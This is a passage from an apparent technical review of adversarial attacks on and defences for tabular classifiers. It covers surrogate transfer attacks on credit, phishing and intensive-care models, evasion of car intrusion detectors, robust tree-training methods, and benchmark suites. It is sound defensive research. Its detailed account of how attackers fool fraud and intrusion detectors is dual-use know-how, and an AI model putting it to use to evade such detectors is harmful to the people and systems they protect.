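| RLN (network) | 7.8 | 11.8 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 46.9 | 70.7 |
| TabTransformer (network) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 79.9 | 46.6 | 39.6 | 60.8 |
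| TabNet (network) | 28.1 | 24.2 | 87.5 | 77.9 | 11.9 | 67.4 |
| STG (network) | 55.4 | 58.5 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 47.2 | 73.2 |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation) | 30.8 | 32.7 | 82.2 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 57.3 |
| TabICL (foundation) | 34.8 | 36.8 | 86.5 | 61.3 | 27.7 | 56.7 |

On credit data, adversarial examples built on the neural networks VIME or RLN fooled both tree models on most loans. Examples built on XGBoost were much less effective against neural networks, lowering VIME's recall only from 67.1% to 50.7% and STG's from 66.0% to 63.8%.

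An attack that works on one tree model may not work as well on another. On phishing data, addresses crafted to attack XGBoost left its recall at 16.3% and the random forest's at 78.8%. On all three tasks, TabTransformer was a better surrogate for XGBoost than the random forest was.

No surrogate was best everywhere. On intensive-care data, examples built on TabNet lowered the forest's recall to 11.9%, almost as low as the direct attack did, while examples built on nearly all the other networks had little effect. TabNet chooses which features to use in a series of steps, somewhat as a tree does, which may be why the two share weaknesses on this task. But examples built on the forest lowered TabNet's recall only from 79.7% to 70.6%.

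The foundation models were the best surrogates for XGBoost on intensive-care data and among the better ones for the forest. They also need no training, but how well their attacks transfer depends on which labelled rows they get as context. Djilani and colleagues attacked TabPFNv2 on credit data, using a second copy of it as the surrogate. The target's recall fell to 9.2% when the copy had the same context, to 32.6% when it had other rows from the same training set, and to 46.0% when it had only a tenth of the target's rows. The surrogates in the main table also learned from the target's training set, so an outsider with different data might do worse.

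### When the transferred attack is the stronger one

On credit data, examples built on VIME without querying the forest fooled it on more loans than the direct attack did, even though the direct attack used the forest's scores. The direct attack therefore made the forest look more robust than it was. Chance does not explain the gap of 21 percentage points, because both figures in the table are averages over five runs that varied by less than one point.

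A transferred attack can be stronger than a direct one even when the target has a gradient. TabICL detected 10.1% of bad loans under the direct attack and 8.8% under the examples built on VIME. Demontis and colleagues explain that an attack on a smoother surrogate model may avoid the points where a search on the target gets stuck.

The transferred attack cannot replace the direct one, though. On phishing data, no surrogate brought the forest's accuracy below 76.3%, while the direct attack brought it to 48.3%. An evaluator should run both and count an input as robust only if every attack on it fails. For XGBoost on credit data, accuracy was 10.3% under the direct attack and 10.2% on the VIME examples. If the two attacks failed on different loans, the combined accuracy would be much lower than either figure. Once the attacks on the other models exist, the second test takes almost no extra computation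 because the target only has to classify the saved records.

### Why networks make better surrogates

Averaging the results by model family shows that the asymmetry holds on all three tasks. These are the percentage points of recall that a transferred attack removed on average, with "networks" meaning the five conventional ones:

| Built on | Used on | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
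| Networks | Trees | 41 | 23 | 12 |
| Trees | Networks | 19 | 13 | 4 |
| One tree model | The other tree model | 26 | 26 | 12 |
| Foundation models | Trees | 32 | 26 | 22 |

One of several hypotheses is that the attacks on the trees were weaker, since they relied on the genetic search alone. Djilani and colleagues found that the number of search rounds mattered mainly on phishing data and for the two tree models, so the search on the trees was probably unfinished.

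An attack's success on its own surrogate does not determine how well it transfers. On phishing data, the attack on VIME made VIME miss only 49% of the addresses it had detected, and the same examples made XGBoost miss 25% of those it had detected. The attack on XGBoost made XGBoost miss 83% of the addresses it had detected but made VIME miss only 4% of its own.

Perhaps the examples built on networks lie further past the decision boundary. The genetic search is designed to keep each record close to the original, while the gradient attack keeps raising the loss. Demontis and colleagues note that examples which a surrogate misclassifies with high confidence transfer better than those it only narrowly misclassifies. The stump example is similar, since the attack on the logistic regression moved five times as far in $x_1$ as the attack on the stumps.

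In a malware experiment reported in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) built adversarial examples on a small neural network and tested them on a random forest with 30 features. The forest misclassified 11.8% of files without any attack. At a perturbation budget of 0.10 standard deviations, it misclassified 45.4% under the fast gradient sign method and 36.2% under projected gradient descent, which is normally the stronger attack. They conclude that the repeated steps of projected gradient descent exploit quirks of the neural network that the forest does not share.

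However, projected gradient descent moved the inputs about a fifth less in $L_2$ distance than the single-step attack. At a budget of 0.10, it moved them about as far as the single-step attack did at 0.075, where the forest misclassified 38.9%. Comparing the attacks at equal distance therefore shrinks the gap from 9.2 percentage points to 2.7. At the largest budget, nearly 8 points remain after the same adjustment, so distance explains much of the difference but not all. The experiment covers one pair of models and changes only feature values, without rebuilding the files.

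*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) summarises another hypothesis, proposed in 2019, that adversarial vulnerability is a property of the dataset. In this account, some features predict the label well but change easily, and any model trained on the data may rely on them. This would explain why attacks transfer between model families but not, on its own, why they transfer more easily in one direction. It could explain both if networks rely a little on many features and trees rely heavily on a few. An attack on a network would then change most of the features that a tree uses, while an attack on a tree would miss most of those that a network uses.

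How well an attack transfers seems to depend on the target as well as the attack. XGBoost's examples removed an average of 30, 34 and 18 points from the two foundation models on credit, phishing and intensive care, but only 21, 12 and 6 points from the conventional networks. Every target received the same records, so the attack's strength and distance cannot explain the difference. The foundation models may have learned something closer to what trees learn. Some of the synthetic tables used to pretrain TabICL came from a generator that uses XGBoost.

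Trees can sometimes work as surrogates. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) attacked language models that classify network traffic. Examples built on XGBoost succeeded 50.1% of the time on average, and those built on logistic regression 50.5%. To distinguish between the explanations, an evaluator could attack XGBoost and a network with the same search, continue until both models are equally confident in the wrong label, and compare only examples that were moved the same distance from the original inputs.

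### Intrusion detectors for vehicles

A car's control units exchange messages over a shared line called the Controller Area Network. In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) tested detectors that look for malicious messages on this line. Each message carries up to eight bytes, each with a value from 0 to 255, and the adversarial attacks could change each byte by at most 1 or 5.

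Hossain and Moriano assume an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, but they computed every gradient attack on a neural network and then tried the same messages on the tree models. The results for trees therefore measure how well attacks transfer from the neural network, and an attack that used the trees' structure might do more damage.

In one scenario, the malicious messages switch on the car's reverse lights. The table shows the percentage of these messages that each detector missed at the larger budget. Extra trees are a kind of random forest that picks its thresholds at random.

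| Detector | No attack | Fast gradient sign method | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.8 | 1.8 | 95.0 |
| Random forest | 1.7 | 1.7 | 92.7 |
| Extra trees | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50.3 |
| XGBoost | 2.1 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Neural network | 11.0 | 11.0 | 45.5 |

Projected gradient descent did more damage to the random forest and XGBoost than to the neural network. Extra trees did better, which fits the account by Demontis and colleagues, because their thresholds are random and so less likely to lie right next to the values of one class. But when the malicious messages switched the reverse lights off, extra trees missed 99.7% of them, as did the random forest.

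The trees missed exactly as many of these messages after the fast gradient sign method was applied as before. This would happen if the network's gradient was zero for these messages, since the attack would then leave them unchanged. Projected gradient descent starts from a random point within the budget, so its success may owe more to random noise than to the network's gradient. Trying random changes of the same size would test this.

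The study's other figures make its findings less clear. For the decision tree under the fast gradient sign method, Hossain and Moriano report a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.117, measured on harmless and malicious messages together. The missed messages and false alarms they report separately would give a coefficient of about 0.93, so the two sets of figures must describe different altered messages.

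The reported attack success rates also need careful interpretation because they include messages that the detector misses even without an attack. In a scenario with false engine temperatures, the neural network missed all of the altered messages, which Hossain and Moriano call a complete failure under attack. But there were only six altered messages, and the network had already missed all 88 of the original malicious ones. Hossain and Moriano also don't claim that an altered message still has its original effect on the car, so some of the messages that got through may have been harmless.

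### Naive Bayes

None of these studies includes naive Bayes as a surrogate or a target. The closest evidence is the spam game by Dalvi and colleagues, in which the spammer trained a naive Bayes surrogate on the filter's latest decisions, but both models belonged to the same family.

Transfer between naive Bayes and logistic regression should be easy to predict. With yes-or-no word features, both models are linear, so an evaluator who has both can calculate the effect of a transferred edit without running an attack. Suppose adding three good words lowers the logistic regression's spam score by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.2, and the naive Bayes score by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. A spammer who adds the two words that work best against logistic regression lowers the naive Bayes score by 0.6. The two that work best against naive Bayes would lower it by 1.3.

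Naive Bayes and logistic regression are likely to weight words differently when the words occur together. If "meeting" and "agenda" always appear in the same messages, naive Bayes counts the evidence twice, while logistic regression can divide one weight between them. Trees are not linear, so an evaluator would have to run the attacks to measure transfer between trees and naive Bayes.

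## Boosted trees trained to resist attack

Developers usually defend neural networks by adversarial training. At each step the program attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs. Andriushchenko and Hein write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x_i+\delta;\theta),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximization finds the attacker's best change to training example $i$, and the outer minimization trains the model against such changes. Neural networks use gradients for both. With trees, the attack has to work without a gradient, and training can't adjust the split thresholds in small steps. Boosting adds another difficulty because it never changes a tree after adding it, so an altered example that fools the model in round 500 can influence only later trees.

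### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues kept the idea of adversarial training but replaced the attack with their fast one-feature-at-a-time search. In each of 1,000 boosting rounds, they ran the search on all 11,876 training images of 2s and 6s. It could change up to 28 of the 784 pixels, too few to make a 2 look like a 6 to a person. They then fitted the next tree to both the original and altered images, all with the correct labels. The model trained on more than 11 million altered images over the whole run, but on fewer than 24,000 images in each round.

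The hardened trees needed six levels instead of four to reach an acceptable error. With that change, the hardened model misclassified 0.20% of test images and ordinary boosted trees 0.25%, a difference of one image. Under $L_0$, the hardened model appeared harder to fool than any of the other seven models. Under $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, it was easier to fool than ordinary boosted trees.

The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. The exact solver was still running on the hardened model after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues started it from the fast attack's result and took the best solution it found within an hour. That solution gives only an upper bound on the smallest change. A bound below the ordinary model's exact minimum proves that the hardened model is easier to fool, but a bound above it doesn't prove that the hardened model is harder to fool, because the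 true minimum could be lower. The $L_0$ test also started from the same search that had produced the training images, so it may have missed the same weaknesses.

A likely reason the method failed under the other distances is that it trained against an $L_0$ attack. An $L_0$ attacker can set a pixel to any value, so training against one does not push thresholds away from common pixel values. It does favour models that rely a little on many pixels, and an $L_\infty$ attacker can change all of those slightly. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) suggests instead that the earliest trees were never trained on the later attacks and remained weak points. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because Andriushchenko and Hein later used the same procedure with the Cube attack, which works under $L_\infty$, and raised the exact $L_\infty$ robust accuracy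 on these digits from 10.4% to 84.9%.

### Choosing thresholds by their worst case

Chen and colleagues changed how the program chooses each split instead of adding altered data. Ordinary training tries many features and thresholds and keeps the split with the highest score. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, squared error, a starting prediction of zero and no regularisation, the score is proportional to

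$$S = \frac{\big(\sum_{\text{left}} y\big)^2}{n_{\text{left}}} + \frac{\big(\sum_{\text{right}} y\big)^2}{n_{\text{right}}} - \frac{\big(\sum_{\text{all}} y\big)^2}{n}.$$

This is the amount by which the split reduces the squared error, and an empty side contributes nothing. Consider five training points and an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.1:

| Point | Class | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
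| A | −1 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| B | −1 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| C | +1 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| D | +1 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| E | +1 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

Splitting $x_1$ at 0.50 separates the classes perfectly and scores $2 + 3 - 0.2 = 4.8$. Splitting $x_2$ at 0.50 leaves C on the wrong side and scores 2.13, so ordinary training splits on $x_1$. But every point lies within 0.1 of the threshold on $x_1$, so an attacker can move any of them across it, while no point lies that close to the threshold on $x_2$.

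Robust splitting gives each split the lowest score that the attacker can force. Five movable points have 32 possible arrangements, and the number doubles with each further point, so Chen and colleagues check only four:

| Arrangement of the movable points | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None crosses the threshold | 4.8 | 2.13 |
| All go to the left | 0 | 2.13 |
| All go to the right | 0 | 2.13 |
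| All switch sides | 4.8 | 2.13 |

The lowest score is 0 for $x_1$ and 2.13 for $x_2$, so robust splitting chooses $x_2$. The resulting stump gets four of the five points right whatever the attacker does. The stump on $x_1$ gets all five right without an attack and none right in the worst case.

Chen and colleagues built this rule into XGBoost and tested it with attacks not used in training, and it did not fail as adversarial boosting had. On the 2s and 6s, the average minimum perturbation found by the exact solver rose from 0.064 to 0.315 in $L_\infty$, while accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.7%. The robust trees again had six levels instead of four. Although training considered only $L_\infty$, the exact minimum also became 2.6 times as large in $L_1$ and 4.3 times as large in $L_2$.

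The benefit was much smaller on some other datasets. On RNA sequences, the average minimum rose from 0.034 to 0.054 in $L_\infty$ and by only 10% in $L_1$, while accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. These averages cover only inputs that the model classifies correctly, so they leave out the extra mistakes. On the particle-physics task, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.9%, and the exact solver ran out of time, so the only evidence of robustness there comes from the label-only attack by Cheng and colleagues. That attack had greatly overstated the exact minimum for other boosted trees on the same task.

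### Training on a certified bound

Andriushchenko and Hein train the ensemble to pass their own certificate, which adds up the worst leaf that an attacker could reach in each tree. Let $\tilde G(x_i, y_i)$ be this sum for training example $i$, counted so that positive values favour the correct class. The next tree $T$ should minimise

$$\sum_i \exp\Big(-\tilde G(x_i,y_i) - \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y_i\,T(x_i+\delta)\Big).$$

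Robust boosting bases each example's weight on its worst-case score instead of its ordinary score. If a correctly classified example has a score of 2 without an attack but a worst-case score of −1, its weight rises from about 0.14 to about 2.7.

The program builds each tree one split at a time. For a given threshold, finding the best leaf values is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The program then prunes each tree so that adding it to the ensemble lowers the bound on the training loss. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee this, because it lowers the loss only on the altered examples that its attack finds.

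Andriushchenko and Hein compared four kinds of boosted trees on eight two-class tasks, using the exact solver to measure robust accuracy. The table shows six of them, with accuracy in percent before and under attack:

| Task and $L_\infty$ budget | Ordinary | Adversarial training with Cube | Robust splitting | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 99.3 → 19.0 | 100.0 → 73.0 | 99.3 → 86.9 | 99.3 → 93.4 |
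| Diabetes, 0.05 | 77.3 → 44.8 | 73.4 → 53.2 | 77.9 → 59.7 | 72.7 → 64.3 |
| RNA, 0.025 | 96.6 → 62.4 | 89.1 → 75.2 | 89.8 → 75.8 | 93.1 → 78.7 |
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 99.6 → 10.4 | 97.7 → 84.9 | 99.5 → 93.1 | 99.3 → 96.2 |
| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 98.3 → 0.2 | 94.5 → 85.9 | 96.9 → 86.8 | 96.4 → 92.0 |
| Two road signs, 0.031 | 99.1 → 94.0 | 99.0 → 91.6 | 98.5 → 90.3 | 97.4 → 95.3 |

Training on the bound gave the highest robust accuracy on all eight tasks. Its largest drop in ordinary accuracy was 4.6 percentage points, on diabetes. On the road signs, models built with adversarial training or robust splitting were less robust than ordinary boosted trees, so a developer can't assume that a defence helps without testing it.

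The model trained on the bound has almost all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, while the ordinary and adversarially trained models have many close to 0 or 1. More than 80% of the pixels in the digit images are either 0 or 1. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel (0) to 0.3 or lower a white one (1) to 0.7, but can't push either across a threshold in between. A tiny change is enough to cross a threshold close to the pixel's original value.

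Training is slow on large datasets. In the worst case, its running time grows with the square of the number of examples, so doubling the data can quadruple the time, whereas XGBoost's time would slightly more than double. Testing the finished model with the certificate is fast. On all ten digits, the certificate took 4.6 seconds for the whole test set and guaranteed a robust accuracy of 84.2%, while the exact solver took 5.5 days and gave 87.5%. All these comparisons use $L_\infty$, so they don't show whether the gains carry over to other distances, as the gains from robust splitting did on the digits.

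### Attackers with rules and a budget

The four arrangements that robust splitting checks do not always include the worst one. For example, with a threshold of 0.50, a budget of 0.1, negative points at 0.20, 0.45 and 0.55, and positive points at 0.46, 0.54 and 0.80, the lowest score among the four is 0.67. But if the attacker moves only the point at 0.45 across the threshold, each side has as many positive points as negative ones, so the split no longer helps separate the classes and its score is 0.

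Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, in *TREANT*, avoid this by letting the attacker decide separately for each point. For every possible split, they divide the training points into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those that the attacker can send either way. With $\ell$ for the loss on one point, and $a$ and $b$ for the left and right leaf values, they minimise

$$\sum_{\text{always left}} \ell(a, y) + \sum_{\text{always right}} \ell(b, y) + \sum_{\text{either}} \max\{\ell(a,y),\, \ell(b,y)\}.$$

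This is convex in $a$ and $b$ for common loss functions, so a solver can find the best leaf values without listing the arrangements. In the six-point example, the solver sets both leaves to zero and correctly finds that the split brings no improvement.

Later splits can still undo this protection. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with seven points, labelled −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, in which the attacker can move only the point labelled 0 across the first threshold. The best leaf values are −1.5 on the left and 1.6 on the right. The attacker does most damage by pushing the movable point to the right, for a total squared error of 3.7. If the program splits the right side again and puts this point in a leaf with one of the 2s, the natural value for that leaf is 1, the mean of its two labels. But the attacker can then leave the point on the left, where its squared error is $1.5^2 = 2.25$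 instead of 1, so the extra split raises the total to 3.75.

TREANT prevents this by adding a constraint for each point the attacker can move. Here, the point's error on the right must stay at 2.25 or more, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. The new leaf then gets the value 1.5 instead of 1, and the total error falls to 3.

The attacker in TREANT follows rules instead of a distance limit. Each rule specifies which feature the attacker can change, from what starting values, by how much, and how much of the attacker's budget the change uses. On data about credit-card defaults, for example, the attacker can lower a bill of between 20,000 and 500,000 Taiwan dollars by 4,000, using 10 units of the budget. Other rules cover late payments and credit limits, and the attacker can keep applying rules until the budget runs out. Rules can restrict a feature to changing in one direction, which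 the usual distance limits cannot do.

To test the finished models, Calzavara and colleagues listed every combination of threshold crossings that the rules allow, so their figures are exact for this attacker. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results at the largest budget, which every method also used in training:

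| Data | Adversarial boosting | Robust splitting | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit-card default | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Adversarial boosting did better than robust splitting here, but in Andriushchenko and Hein's tests robust splitting beat adversarial training on six of eight tasks. Those tests used the $L_\infty$ attacker, which Chen and colleagues designed robust splitting to resist. The ranking of defences therefore depends on the attacker, and a developer should test them against the attacker they expect.

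TREANT's lead may be partly due to the type of ensemble. Calzavara and colleagues compared a random forest of their trees with boosted trees, but ordinary random forests already withstood the same attacks better than ordinary boosted trees. They report only a slight loss of performance on unattacked data. They did not test the models under the standard distances.

### Accuracy and training time compared

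*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, published in July 2025, compares eight training methods on six datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The researchers tuned each model for accuracy both with and without an attack, then measured its robust accuracy under $L_\infty$ with an exact solver. One of the methods, Groot, is a newer form of robust splitting that finds the true worst case for each threshold in constant time. These are the median results on payment fraud and on Ionosphere, a set of 351 radar signals:

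| Model | Fraud, accuracy (%) | Fraud, training (seconds) | Ionosphere, accuracy (%) | Ionosphere, training (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77 → 10 | 0.3 | 92 → 83 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76 → 3 | 2.2 | 85 → 80 | 0.19 |
| Forest with Groot | 77 → 76 | 2.5 | 94 → 92 | 0.53 |
| Forest with robust splitting | 76 → 73 | 2.2 | 94 → 88 | 0.28 |
| Boosted trees with robust splitting | 74 → 41 | 3.1 | 91 → 80 | 0.29 |
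| Andriushchenko and Hein's method | 78 → 78 | 2,823 | 92 → 90 | 36 |
| TREANT forest | did not finish | – | 91 → 88 | 2,905 |

Training for robustness barely reduced accuracy on either task, and Groot took only a few seconds. Andriushchenko and Hein's method was slightly more robust than Groot on the fraud task but took more than 1,000 times as long to train. TREANT took 48 minutes for 351 rows and exceeded the 48-hour limit for tuning, training and verification on the three largest datasets.

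The fraud figures need some caution. The researchers chose the budget so that attacks would succeed on about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions, but in the main test they succeeded on 87%. Because the budget was only 0.00015, many payments must lie extremely close to a threshold, and a small difference between two forests may have had a large effect. Accuracy also doesn't show how much fraud each model catches, and the researchers note that a model can look robust by mostly predicting the more common class.

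On wine, German credit and census data, an ordinary forest tuned for robustness came within two percentage points of the most robust specialised method, so tuning is worth trying first. But tuning requires verifying the robustness of every candidate model. Groot forests and forests with robust splitting trained fastest but took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. Models trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's method took about a tenth of their training time to verify.

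### Retraining on Square Attack examples

Rajhans and Khawarey returned to altered training data in 2026, with a simpler procedure than adversarial boosting. They ran Square Attack, the random search that had exposed XGBoost's weakness on phishing data, on training examples at the full budget of 0.3 standard deviations. They added altered copies equal to 25% of the training set and retrained the model once. The table gives the Robustness Index, the average accuracy over all budgets, when they attacked the model with Square Attack before and after retraining:

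| Data | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.372 | 0.755 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.769 | 0.720 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | XGBoost | 0.299 | 0.374 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | Random forest | 0.184 | 0.340 |

Retraining lowered XGBoost's accuracy on unattacked inputs by only 0.1 percentage points on phishing, and the random forest's by 0.4 points on phishing and 0.7 on network traffic. Rajhans and Khawarey think the forest became less robust on phishing because the altered copies were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust. The 0.049 drop in robustness is also about as large as chance could produce with 300 test inputs.

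The retrained forest for network traffic had a higher index but was still only 7% accurate at the largest budget. Some of the gain on phishing may also have little practical value, because retraining may mainly have protected the model against feature values that no real web page would produce.

Rajhans and Khawarey also tested the retrained models with two attacks not used in training. On network traffic, XGBoost's index rose by 0.045 under ZOO and by 0.081 under HopSkipJump, so the benefit was not limited to Square Attack. But neither attack is a demanding test, because ZOO works badly on XGBoost and HopSkipJump was given few queries. They report no other distance and no certificate for the retrained models.

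### Choosing classifiers at random

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a defence that works with any type of classifier. It ranks features higher if the original model relies on them more and if small random changes to them affect its accuracy less. It then trains several classifiers on different sets of high-ranking features, with noise added to the data. For each prediction, it picks about a third of these classifiers at random and adds up their outputs, so an attacker who submits the same input twice may get different answers.

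They tested it only with a support vector machine as the original model, on 600 artificial points with ten features. A label-only attack that minimises the $L_2$ distance succeeded on every point against the original model and on 32.5% against the ensemble. Accuracy without an attack rose from 94.2% to 96.5%. The attack succeeded on only 35.6% of points when all the classifiers took part in every prediction, so most of the protection did not come from the randomness.

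The attack in the experiment assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer and that one class fills a convex region. The ensemble may break both assumptions, so a lower success rate could mean that the attack no longer works properly, not that adversarial inputs have become rarer. Submitting each input several times and taking the majority answer would remove much of the randomness. The experiment includes no tree ensemble, so the effect on boosted trees is unknown.

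## What benchmark suites cover and how to add trees and naive Bayes

Most studies of attacks on trees use their own datasets, budgets and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. Benchmark suites such as RobustBench, TabularBench and TabAttackBench fix these choices for all users. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library that supplies attacks and defences and lets users choose the task. None of the four covers both tree ensembles and naive Bayes with the attacks that suit them best.

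### What the existing suites cover

| Suite | Models | Attacks | Data | Feature constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | image classifiers | $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks, corrupted images | images | – |
| TabularBench | neural networks for tables | Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) | 5 tabular datasets | yes |
| TabAttackBench | logistic regression, 3 neural networks | 5 gradient attacks | 11 tabular datasets | none |
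| ART | most kinds, including tree ensembles | dozens, with and without gradients | the user's own | up to the user |

RobustBench, which dates from 2020, is built around images, so it does not cover any credit or fraud models. Its entry in the table follows He and colleagues' overview of benchmarks.

Djilani and colleagues took their credit, phishing and intensive-care datasets from TabularBench. Its other two datasets cover botnet traffic, with 756 features, and malware, with 24,222. They left these out because the foundation models they tested accept at most 500 features. They say the suite's own evaluation covers deep tabular models, but they ran its attack, CAA, on XGBoost and a random forest without difficulty. The datasets and constraints can therefore be used for trees as they are. The suite still needs a stronger attack on trees, since CAA's genetic search missed many adversarial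 inputs to the random forest.

TabAttackBench, by He and colleagues, has more datasets but cannot test trees, because all five of its attacks need a gradient. The attacks come from work on images, and the benchmark includes only those that assume full access to the model. The benchmark's attacks also ignore feature constraints, so a column that records whether someone is married can end up at 0.3.

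The suite's success rate can overstate an attack's effect because it counts every input that the model gets wrong after the attack, including those it got wrong before. Logistic regression was 63.7% accurate on the suite's particle-physics data, so an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 36.3%.

Of these suites, only the one by He et al. measures whether the altered rows look unusual compared with the rest of the data. On census data, nearly all the rows altered by the three $L_\infty$ attacks were statistical outliers. For an attack that minimises the $L_2$ distance, the share was between 14% and 34%, depending on the model. Whether altered rows look unusual matters most where staff check the model's decisions.

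The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has the most support for tree models. It has classes for decision trees, random forests, extra trees and gradient boosting, and supports XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Its attacks include ZOO, Square Attack, HopSkipJump and SignOPT. The documentation for *art.metrics* also covers the clique certificate for tree ensembles, which is based on code by Chen and colleagues.

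ART has one attack that uses a tree's structure, the leaf search from the 2016 transfer experiments, and it works only on a single tree. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a master's thesis on an older version of the library, Woldeyohannes used this attack on decision trees but had to use label-only attacks on random forests and boosted trees. ART's current list of attacks still has no leaf-tuple attack or exact solver.

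ART's list of model classes has no entry for naive Bayes. A user could wrap a naive Bayes filter in ART's general class for black-box models, but could then run only attacks that use the model's outputs. These attacks are unnecessary for naive Bayes, because sorting the possible edits would give the exact answer.

ART's documentation is also partly out of date. For example, it still lists the MXNet framework, although version 1.20.0 removed support for it, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. Evaluators should check which methods are in the version they install.

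TabularBench would be the easiest suite to extend to trees, by adding ART's certificate and a new leaf-tuple attack. Naive Bayes also needs suitable data, because spam filtering is its standard use with binary features and neither tabular suite includes a spam dataset.

### Two stress tests of XGBoost

In 2026 two research groups tested XGBoost in ways that none of these suites includes. Both manipulated the training data, so their tests don't measure how easily an attacker could evade a trained model.

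Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, worked out how three foundation models turn a table into a prediction, then designed manipulations to disrupt those steps. XGBoost served as a comparison, and they trained it afresh on each altered dataset. The table gives average accuracy in percent for XGBoost and the foundation model TabICL on 24 datasets:

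| Manipulation | What it does | XGBoost | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.2 | 88.8 |
| Noise padding | adds random rows, half as many as the original ones | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| Hub poisoning | flips the labels of rows that lie closest to other rows | 81.4 | 85.5 |
| Centroid injection | adds a wrongly labelled row at the centre of a class | 85.8 | 88.5 |
| Boundary poisoning | flips labels near the decision boundary | 84.0 | 87.7 |
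| Cube warp | replaces values with their cube roots | 86.2 | 88.6 |
| Soft-exponential warp | stretches values along an exponential curve | 84.6 | 86.5 |
| Rank warp | replaces values with their ranks | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| SVD burial | shrinks the strongest patterns in the table and magnifies the weakest | 75.2 | 83.8 |

TabICL was at least as accurate as XGBoost in every test. Its lead grew from 2.6 percentage points on the original data to 4.1 under hub poisoning and 8.6 under SVD burial. SVD burial uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to break a table into patterns of variation, then divides the strength of the top quarter of patterns by 10 and multiplies that of the rest by 10. This changes the training and test rows together, although another passage in the paper describes a signal added only to the test rows.

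XGBoost lost about 7.5 points when values were replaced with ranks, but this probably has little to do with XGBoost itself. Trees use only the order of the values, which is why taking cube roots had no effect on accuracy, and ranking keeps that order too. Most likely, Biloš and colleagues ranked the training and test rows separately. With 800 training rows and 200 test rows, the median value would have a rank near 400 in training and near 100 in the test, so the learned thresholds would no longer fit.

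The eight manipulations follow fixed recipes and weren't optimized against XGBoost, so a poisoning attack aimed at XGBoost could do more damage. The results also don't show that TabICL is harder to evade than XGBoost. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, an earlier version of TabICL detected about as few bad loans under attack as XGBoost did.

*Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost* (Lopez-Rincon, Kononova and Tonda, 2026) describes a search for whole datasets. The program evolves mathematical formulas, samples 200 points from each, and trains XGBoost and a support vector machine to predict the result. It favours formulas that XGBoost fails to learn but the support vector machine learns well. The support vector machine's success shows that the task is possible. The task is regression, so the models predict a number instead of a class.

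After 61 hours, one run had found a formula as simple as

$$y = -0.000135\,\cos(x_3).$$

The support vector machine learned the formula almost perfectly, while XGBoost predicted the same value everywhere. Lopez-Rincon and colleagues traced this to a constant in XGBoost's code. The library rejects any split that improves the training loss by one millionth or less, even if the user sets the minimum improvement to zero. With 160 training points, the squared differences between the formula's values and their mean add up to only about 0.00000006, so XGBoost rejects every split.

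Rescaling the target to a standard deviation of 1 solved the problem, and the same search then found only minimal differences between the two models. LightGBM and scikit-learn's random forests never had the problem, so it came from XGBoost and not from boosted trees in general. XGBoost's developers were working on a correction in November 2026. The problem does not carry over directly to classifiers, because their labels have no scale to shrink, but it gives evaluators a reason to record which library and version they tested.

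### A protocol for attacking all three families

The following protocol suits an evaluator with full access to the models, such as a bank testing its own, who wants to know the worst an attacker could do within stated rules.

The evaluator should first specify, in terms of the original record, which features the attacker can change, by how much or at what cost, and which constraints the altered record must satisfy. Each model then applies its own encoding and scaling to that record. If the evaluator set these limits after scaling, models with differently scaled features would face different attackers. The evaluator should also compare the models at the same false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags almost everything will look robust if the test counts only missed attacks.

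Each model then faces the strongest attack available for its family:

| Model | Main attack | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes with discrete features | sorting the possible edits | finds the exact minimum in $L_0$ almost instantly |
| Naive Bayes with normal distributions | gradient attack | the score is smooth |
| Tree ensemble | leaf-tuple attack, or the exact solver if the model is small enough | both read the thresholds from the trees |
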